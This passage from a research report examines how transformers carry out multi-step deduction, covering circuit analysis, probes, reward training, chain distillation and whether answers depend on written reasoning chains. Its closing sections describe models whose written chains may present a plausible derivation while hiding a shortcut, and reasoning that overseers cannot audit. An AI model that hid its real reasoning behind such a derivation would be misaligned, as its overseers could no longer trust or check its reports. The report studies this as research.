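Routes can have up to 15 links, and the model solves the longer ones differently. While it climbs from the target, it also climbs from several other nodes and stores the partial routes at prompt positions it no longer uses for anything else. It then joins them in the last layers, much as theory suggests a shallow model could. When this isn't enough, it makes an informed guess by checking whether the nodes below its current position are leaves. The scrubbing results fit this account, since on long routes the first four layers still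 mostly behaved as expected but the last two did not.

A single model can therefore combine a step-by-step procedure of limited depth, a way of extending it and a rule of thumb, and still get nearly everything right. We can't tell from a high score which of these produced a particular answer.

Maltoni and Ferrara found the same method in their own models after removing the numbering pattern from the data, so the model had not depended on that cue. They note that exactly how the model joins the partial routes is still unexplained. They also failed to train a six-layer model on yes-or-no answers, which shows that having enough layers to climb the tree doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do so.

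### Circuits for written steps

Maltoni and Ferrara also examined a model that writes its steps, the two-layer model trained on chains for the five-implication task. Its horizontal reasoning turned out to be easy to follow. It relies on *induction heads*, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. For A→B, B→C and C→D, the model proceeds like this:

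- After writing "A→", it finds the given rule that starts with A and copies its ending, B.
- After writing "A→B" and a comma, it looks for a given rule that starts with B and begins the next step with that letter.
- After the last step, it looks for D, the letter in the question, among the endings of the rules it has written. If D is there, it answers 1.

On 4,096 new problems, an average of more than 99 per cent of the relevant attention went to the expected rule. The last of these operations matters most for faithfulness, because it means the model takes its answer from the chain. Partway through one training run that supports this, the model wrote every chain correctly but got the final answer right only 55 per cent of the time, because it had not yet formed the circuit that checks the chain. In Pengmei and colleagues' models, by contrast, correct answers often came before correct chains.

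The evidence is weaker than it could be because Maltoni and Ferrara only observed the model's attention and decoded its activations, without changing anything inside the model to see whether its answer changed accordingly. Altering one rule in a finished chain would be a simple way to test their account.

The same kind of inspection can reveal a shortcut. Maltoni and Ferrara found no induction heads in the direct-answer model that counted letters, so they looked for another explanation of its success.

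### Several procedures at once

Direct-answer models are harder to describe when the problems have more complicated rules. Vompa and Tammet used an eight-layer model's own output weights to read a tentative answer after each layer, a method similar to a probe. They tested the model separately on problems whose rules all had one condition and on problems whose rules all had three.

When each rule had one condition, the right answer to a problem with n steps usually became readable after about log₂(n) layers, as it would if the model were joining rules in pairs. When each rule had three conditions, the answer became readable after about n layers, as it would if the model were deriving facts one round at a time. So the model may use different procedures for different problems, which would make sense because joined rules with several conditions quickly become unwieldy.

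Neither procedure explains all the results. In models with more layers, the method increasingly showed intermediate facts as proved when Vompa and Tammet applied it to every item in a problem. Joining A→B and B→C into A→C wouldn't produce that result, because it never establishes B. But models that simply derived facts round by round shouldn't need anywhere near 48 layers to match written chains on six-step problems. Vompa and Tammet suggest that the models do something between the two procedures, and they describe their account as an interpretation.

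They also point to a limit on what better tools could achieve. A more flexible probe can find more complicated patterns, but Sutter and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, showed that a flexible enough probe can match any network to any algorithm, even if the network can't do the task. If only a very powerful probe can find an algorithm in a model, the probe may be carrying out the algorithm itself.

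### Pretrained models

Deduction without written steps seems to be much weaker in large pretrained models. Vompa and Tammet gave their problems to open models with about 30 billion parameters and asked for only the answer. The models did no better than chance on label-priority problems with two or more steps, and their scores fell below 70 per cent on rule-priority problems with more than two. One of them, Qwen 3, scored over 90 per cent on both kinds when it wrote out its steps.

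This is a test of prompting, so it doesn't show how well these models would answer if they were trained to answer directly. It does suggest that ordinary pretraining doesn't produce the kind of deduction that a model with a few million parameters can learn from suitable data.

Pretrained models can answer some questions that require combining two facts from memory. They often fail when the second fact has appeared only on its own in training, which *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes to a mismatch between the layers that represent the linking entity and the layers that have to use it. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* gives much the same explanation for small models, so at least this finding from toy models seems to carry over to pretrained models.

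Researchers have also found recognisable stages inside pretrained models as they solve logic problems. Maltoni and Ferrara review several such studies. Hong and colleagues (2025) studied Mistral and Gemma models of up to 27 billion parameters and found separate groups of components that retrieve the relevant rule, process it and give the answer. Kim and colleagues (2025) found similar circuits for syllogisms in four families of models, but background knowledge interfered with the logic.

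The problems in these studies need only one or two steps. Maltoni and Ferrara add that the models often solve only 70 to 80 per cent of them, and that researchers usually can't rule out that the models are using a sophisticated shortcut that resembles a logical procedure. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, finds significant progress but no unified theory of how language models carry out several steps internally.

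Some developers are trying a method for pretrained models that falls between writing out steps and answering at once. The model produces a few lists of numbers, feeds them back in as if they were words and then answers. This lets it pass on intermediate results without putting them into words. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) compared several versions of this method using a Llama model with a billion parameters. On school mathematics problems with very short chains, the model answered 62 per cent correctly when it wrote out its steps. The two best established versions of the method scored 53 and 54 per cent, using six hidden steps in place of about 27 tokens. With realistic chains of about 350 tokens, the versions tested reached about 35 per cent of the accuracy of written steps.

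These hidden steps can be readable. One method in the comparison trains a second model to turn each hidden step back into the written step it replaces, and Yerram and colleagues' own method builds each hidden step by averaging the representations of several words. A reader could then check what the model was working on, although this wouldn't prove that the answer depended on it.

### Unreadable or unexamined

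Gontier and colleagues called the internal strategies of their no-proof model harder to interpret, but they had not tried to interpret them. Later work on small models suggests that the strategies seemed harder to interpret mostly because nobody had looked. Brinkmann and colleagues could explain nearly all of a model's behaviour on routes of up to five links, although the model wrote down none of its search, so inference inside the layers is not inherently unreadable.

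Researchers could reasonably study the kinship model in the same way. In the example from 2020, it may have derived that Gregorio is Betty's grandson, or it may just have counted generations. Researchers could use a probe to check its activations for each of these. If the probe showed that the model tracked generations, causal scrubbing could test whether stories with the same difference in generation were interchangeable, which would show whether the model follows anything like the written proof.

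But the successes so far depend on conditions that larger models don't meet. Brinkmann and colleagues studied a model with one attention component per layer, on a task with a single correct route that they could compare with the activations. Maltoni and Ferrara's tools worked well partly because their model was shallow, used the same weights to read and write tokens, and received every rule in a fixed position. Even in these small models, how partial routes are joined remains unexplained, and changing the number of conditions per rule was enough to change the procedure the model appeared to use.

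A written chain also gives the reader a list of claimed steps to check, whereas using a probe requires first guessing what the model might be representing, so no probe can fully replace it. Vompa and Tammet warn that improving reasoning without written steps could lead to more capable systems whose decisions are even harder to audit. Their method eases this concern slightly, since the models that deduced best without writing steps had also learned to write them, and their intermediate conclusions became easier to read as the models gained layers.

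## Large reasoning models and training by reward

In nearly all the experiments so far, chain-first models learned by copying chains written by a program, a person or another model. Large reasoning models also write a long chain before they answer. But for part of their training, developers give them problems and reward right answers, and the models develop their own chains. Tong and colleagues acknowledged that a weakness found in models trained to copy proofs may not carry over to models trained this way.

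### How training by reward works

Training by reward starts from a model that can already solve some of the problems. In its simplest form, one round goes like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, each with a chain and an answer. It picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, without checking the chain.
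3. The program subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make every token of the attempts with positive scores more likely, and every token of the others less likely.

Training by reward uses the model's own output, which removes the exposure bias that comes from training a model to copy examples. If the model often makes a certain mistake, its training includes attempts that continue from that mistake, and the attempts that recover earn a reward.

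The drawback is that the reward is coarse. Every token in a correct attempt gets the same credit, even if it belongs to a pointless or invalid step. If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

### Learning long chains from short problems

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, worked out when such a coarse reward can teach a general procedure. Their task gives two separate lines of arrows in any order, then a starting letter. The model has to name the last letter on the starting letter's line. It writes one letter at a time, and the attempt ends when it writes the last letter of either line:

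```
problem         C→D, P→Q, A→B, R→S, B→C, Q→R | B

direct route    C D        reward 1
detour          A B C D    reward 1
lucky jumps     Q C D      reward 1
wrong line      Q R S      reward 0
```

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve this task at every length in a single pass, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. A one-layer transformer can solve it by writing out its steps. But the reward is the same for a direct route and a detour, and the researchers describe weights that make a model move back and forth for an arbitrarily long time and still almost always finish at the correct end.

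They prove that the model learns to take the direct route if the training data include enough easy problems, those that start within a few steps of the end. If every training problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the line away from the end, the model stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the line.

The reason lies in what happens when the model jumps to a distant letter. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end, so its chance of a reward is:

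```
chance of reward  =  (1 − h) × S  +  h × ½
```

Here h is the chance of at least one long jump, and S is the chance of finishing at the right end without one. Suppose the model always moves forward except when it jumps. The formula then gives these chances of a reward:

| Chance of a jump at each step | 3 steps from the end | 30 steps from the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.756 | 0.501 |
| 10% | 0.865 | 0.521 |

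Halving the jumps raises the reward by 0.11 on the short problem but only 0.02 on the long one. On long problems, a slightly better method gets hardly more reward than random guessing, so training has almost nothing to reinforce.

The theorem bounds the training time needed to make each step a correct forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. For lines of n letters, this bound is of order n²/(cε²), where c is the share of easy problems. A long chain needs a very small ε. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the bound grows as n⁴, which makes training slow but is still far better than exponential growth. The proof assumes that the model starts with a slight preference for moving forward over moving backward. It also leaves out problems of intermediate difficulty, but the experiments included them and still worked.

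In one experiment with lines of 12 letters, Ran-Milo and colleagues trained a model on problems that took at most four steps, then tested it on mixtures of problems taking up to four, eight and 11 steps. It solved every test problem by the direct route. A model trained on the full range from one to 11 steps did slightly worse, answering 99.3 per cent of problems correctly and solving 94.2 per cent by the direct route.

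The model generalised to nearly three times as many steps as it saw in training, but the conditions were favourable. Training and test problems contained the same number of arrows, so only the chain got longer. The model also had no position information, and choosing the next letter requires only the latest letter and the given arrows. The 2020 kinship models had none of these advantages. Huang and colleagues proved that copied chains can extend to longer problems in a similarly simple setting, so the task and the architecture may explain the success as much as the reward does.

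### Reward training in pretrained models

Ran-Milo and colleagues ran a similar test on two pretrained models with about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each problem was a shuffled list of equations in 15 variables, such as x4 = x5 + x7 − 1, with arithmetic modulo 2, so every value is 0 or 1. A problem's depth is the length of the longest chain of equations leading to the variable to be solved for. The prompt asked for reasoning before the answer but didn't say how to reason. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems of depth 14.

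| Depth of training problems | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6 | 98.6 |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the models trained only on problems as deep as those in the test had learned practically nothing. Those trained on problems of depth nine or less did very well, although the test problems needed five more steps than any they had trained on.

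The greater variety of the mixed training sets doesn't seem to explain the gain. In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same, and easy problems still helped a good deal. But training on very easy problems alone also failed. The model apparently needs some problems it can already solve and others that are difficult for it.

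A third model, with 100 million parameters, was first trained to copy reasoning chains for word problems with two to ten operations, and then trained by reward. On problems with 20 operations, it scored 43 per cent after reward training on 20-operation problems alone, 79 per cent after training on a mixture of problems with up to 17 operations, and 85 per cent when the mixture went up to 20. These scores count a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts is right, so they reflect what the model can occasionally do more than how reliable it is.

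To examine the procedure that reward training produced, the researchers also had another language model, GPT-5.1, classify 100 correct solutions to problems in which the relevant equations form a single line. It classified 98 as first tracing the equations back from the target and then calculating the values forward. The backward chains that generalised best in Aoki and colleagues' experiments follow the same plan, which the models there had copied. The reward-trained model learned it without being shown examples during this training, although its pretraining data probably included many worked solutions.

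These results strongly suggest that small pretrained models can extend a chain of reasoning beyond the length they were trained on. They don't show that writing out steps works better than answering directly, because all the models in the comparison could write out steps. The data condition also doesn't explain Gontier and colleagues' 2020 result, because their training set included plenty of two-fact puzzles.

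### Copying a reasoning model's chains

A developer can also train a smaller model to copy chains from a large reasoning model. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, show that the choice of model to copy matters even when every chain ends in the right answer. They collected chains from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b for the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems, then trained four smaller models on each large model's chains. The table gives the smaller models' average scores, in per cent, on five mathematics tests.

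| Smaller model | Trained on DeepSeek-R1 chains | Trained on gpt-oss chains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The smaller models learned to predict the DeepSeek chains more accurately, yet did worse on the tests. Accuracy averaged over all the tokens in a chain can be misleading, because many tokens are easy to predict and have little to do with the argument. The DeepSeek chains contained more of these tokens.

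The DeepSeek chains also switched to new ideas more often without following them through, and the smaller models learned to do the same. Removing the chains that branched most from the training set raised the average score by 3.6 points.

This may bear on Tong and colleagues' results, since their chains recorded every dead end of a mechanical search. Models trained on more direct proofs might have done better on long problems. But the evidence comes from mathematics tests whose problems aren't graded by number of steps, and a reasoning model switching approaches differs from a search program returning to an earlier state.

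### Why turning reasoning off is not direct-answer training

The easiest way to measure how written reasoning affects a large model's accuracy is to compare its answers with and without it. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,218 such comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences in 2024. Written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8 per cent with written reasoning and 56.1 per cent without it.

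Their own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95 per cent of the gain from chains of thought came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the response. On mathematics and formal logic, chains helped mainly with carrying out a plan rather than making one, and passing the plan to a conventional solver worked better still. This fits the theory that chains matter most when each operation depends on the result of the one before.

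Most of those comparisons predate models that learn through reward to write out their reasoning. Some newer models, including Qwen 3, have a setting that turns this reasoning off. Models that write out their reasoning can do much better on logic problems. In Vompa and Tammet's tests, Qwen 3 did well when it wrote out its steps, while large models that answered at once often did no better than guessing.

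Direct-answer training can work on such problems, since far smaller models in the same study solved nearly all of them after it. A model that normally writes out its reasoning has been under little pressure in training to carry out the whole inference within its layers.

The comparison can also be biased in the other direction, because a reasoning model with its chain turned off may do better than a model trained only on answers. Training on chains improved the direct answers of those small models, and it may do the same for a reasoning model. Some models may also write a few steps in the reply itself, which is why Sprague and colleagues checked that the answer came early in the output.

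A fair comparison would train two copies of the same pretrained model by reward on the same problems. One copy could write a chain of reasoning before answering, and the other would have to answer at once. The researchers would then test both on deeper problems, each in the format it had practised. They would also have to decide whether to give both copies the same number of problems or the same amount of computation, since an attempt with a chain takes far more computation.

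### Accuracy on deeper logic problems

Reasoning models' reported scores on logic problems vary widely. In *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026) cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 55 per cent on multiple-choice questions about syllogisms and similar arguments. But in their own tests, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96 to 100 per cent on three standard sets of logic problems, two of which include problems with up to five steps.

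To find out where accuracy starts to fall, they generated problems with up to 17 steps. They compared written reasoning with a *solver pipeline*, in which the language model only translates the problem into formal logic and a conventional program does the inference. The table shows the percentage of right answers, with the written-reasoning results also broken down by whether the correct answer was true, false or uncertain.

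| Steps | Written reasoning: all | True | False | Uncertain | Solver pipeline: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 92.6 | 98.5 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 80.2 | 86.5 | 100.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 73.2 | 59.0 | 97.4 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 96.2 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 42.7 | 29.4 | 94.1 | 73.7 |

The steady decline in overall accuracy comes mostly from problems where the statement can be proved or disproved. On these, accuracy falls from about 93 per cent at one or two steps to 36 per cent at 14 to 17. Accuracy hardly changes when the right answer is "uncertain", because a model that fails to find a proof can give that answer and be right. The models probably answer "uncertain" more often when they can't complete a long proof, much as the direct-answer model trained on two-step questions appeared to call deeper conclusions false.

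Deeper problems are harder partly because they tend to have more facts and rules, which makes them harder to translate consistently. The solver makes no logical mistakes, yet its pipeline still lost 22 points between the shallowest and deepest problems, compared with 36 for written reasoning. Wang and colleagues add that problems generated from formal logic may suit a solver, so its advantage is best read as an upper limit.

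The test may also be slightly too easy. When building it, the researchers discarded problems on which a language model's answer differed from the solver's. This removes faulty problems, but probably also some sound ones that are hard for language models.

Irrelevant information reduced accuracy less than greater depth did. At six to nine steps, adding facts about other people made almost no difference to the accuracy of written reasoning. As the researchers added more rules that led to irrelevant conclusions, accuracy fell from 83 to 77 per cent.

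This study shows that near-perfect scores on five-step problems are a poor predictor of scores on 15-step ones, at least for models released in 2025. It didn't test models with reasoning turned off, so it can't show whether accuracy would fall faster or more slowly when they answer directly.

### Fine-tuning a reasoning model without chains

Another approach to the missing comparison is to take a model that writes chains and train it further on data without them. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) did this by fine-tuning four reasoning models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. They then tested the models on new chemistry questions, school mathematics and programming. At each stage, they measured accuracy and how often the model still wrote a complete, non-empty chain, whatever its content.

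On chemistry, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing complete chains of reasoning altogether, but their accuracy rose to between 50 and 57 per cent, so checking only the answers would have shown an improvement.

On school mathematics, which was not part of the fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was less accurate when it did not write a complete chain of reasoning. It wrote a complete chain for 60 per cent of the problems and answered 80 per cent of all the problems correctly. With a complete chain it was right 98 per cent of the time, which implies about 53 per cent without one. The missing chain may not explain the whole gap, since the model may have been more likely to fail to write one on problems it found hard.

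Omitting the reasoning section from the training text, rather than including an empty one, had a large effect. With the section omitted, Llama-R1-8B wrote complete reasoning chains 0 per cent of the time on chemistry and 58 per cent on mathematics. With an empty section, the figures were 71 and 100 per cent. Qwen3-8B was more stable with the section omitted. The fourth model, Olmo-3-7B, mostly failed by starting chains that it didn't finish.

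The chain-first objective from the start of the report helps explain one cause, because if the chain in the training text is empty, the term log p(chain | question) rewards the model for leaving the chain empty. Twist and colleagues tried leaving the empty section out of the calculation, training the model on the question and answer in one version and on the answer alone in the other. Both versions preserved many more chains in most cases, but on chemistry Llama-R1-8B still wrote complete chains only 62 per cent of the time with the first and 54 per cent with the second. They also tried training on chains written by GPT-5-mini, which worked very well for Llama-R1-8B but left Olmo-3-7B writing complete chains on just 22 per cent of the mathematics problems.

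The experiment shows that a model can quickly lose the habit of writing reasoning chains, and that this loss may not show up in answer scores. It is weaker evidence about direct answers, because the chemistry training texts gave an explanation before the final answer. A model that had stopped writing a separate chain could still have worked through the problem in its reply.

### Whether the answer depends on the chain

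A complete chain may still not be faithful. The most direct test is to alter or remove a step in a finished chain, have the model continue from there and see whether its answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on that step. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the step or may have corrected the error.

The task largely forces Ran-Milo and colleagues' one-layer model to use the letters it writes, because the model can't find the end of a long line in a single pass. A large pretrained model has many more layers, and might work out an answer internally without using the chain it writes. The small models that gave right answers with wrong chains in an early phase show that the two abilities can develop separately.

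Naturally occurring mistakes offer some evidence that models use their written reasoning. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4 had to order five vehicles by age. A clue said that the limousine was older than the sedan, but the model wrote that it was newer, then answered that the hatchback was second-oldest. The clues make the limousine second-oldest, which the misreading rules out. (The paper lists the hatchback as the correct answer, but this doesn't fit its own clues.) The wrong answer is consistent with the faulty step, as expected if the model was using what it had written. But nobody corrected the step to see whether the answer would change, and a misreading inside the model could have caused both the faulty step and the wrong answer.

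Li and colleagues removed steps earlier, from the chains used for training. Deleting random steps from the gpt-oss chains made the resulting models much worse, while deleting them from the DeepSeek chains did little harm and sometimes helped. Many of the DeepSeek steps were therefore unnecessary for training. Some of them plausibly did little to produce the original answers either, but only a test on finished chains could establish this. Chandra and colleagues found that chains with wrong answers can be useful for training, which is another reason not to judge a chain's role in producing its answer by its effect on a model trained on it.

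Twist and colleagues are cautious about their own models for the same reason. In a small check aided by a language model, they found that the chains the models still wrote after fine-tuning were about as correct as those written before it. They point out that this doesn't show the chains contributed to the answers.

Reward training gives a model no particular reason to write down what led to its answer. In the example with two lines of arrows, a chain that reaches the right end by lucky jumps gets the same reward as one that follows the arrows. A model that finds the answer through a shortcut also gets the same reward whether its chain mentions the shortcut or presents a plausible derivation instead. A reader who sees only the derivation may have no sign that anything is missing.

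Models sometimes show no reasoning at all. Wang and colleagues asked models to give their reasoning along with their answers, but on harder problems some of the Qwen models often gave only an answer. On one problem with at least 14 steps, GPT-5 returned an empty reasoning field. It may still have written out steps in text that OpenAI doesn't show to users, but readers can't check those.
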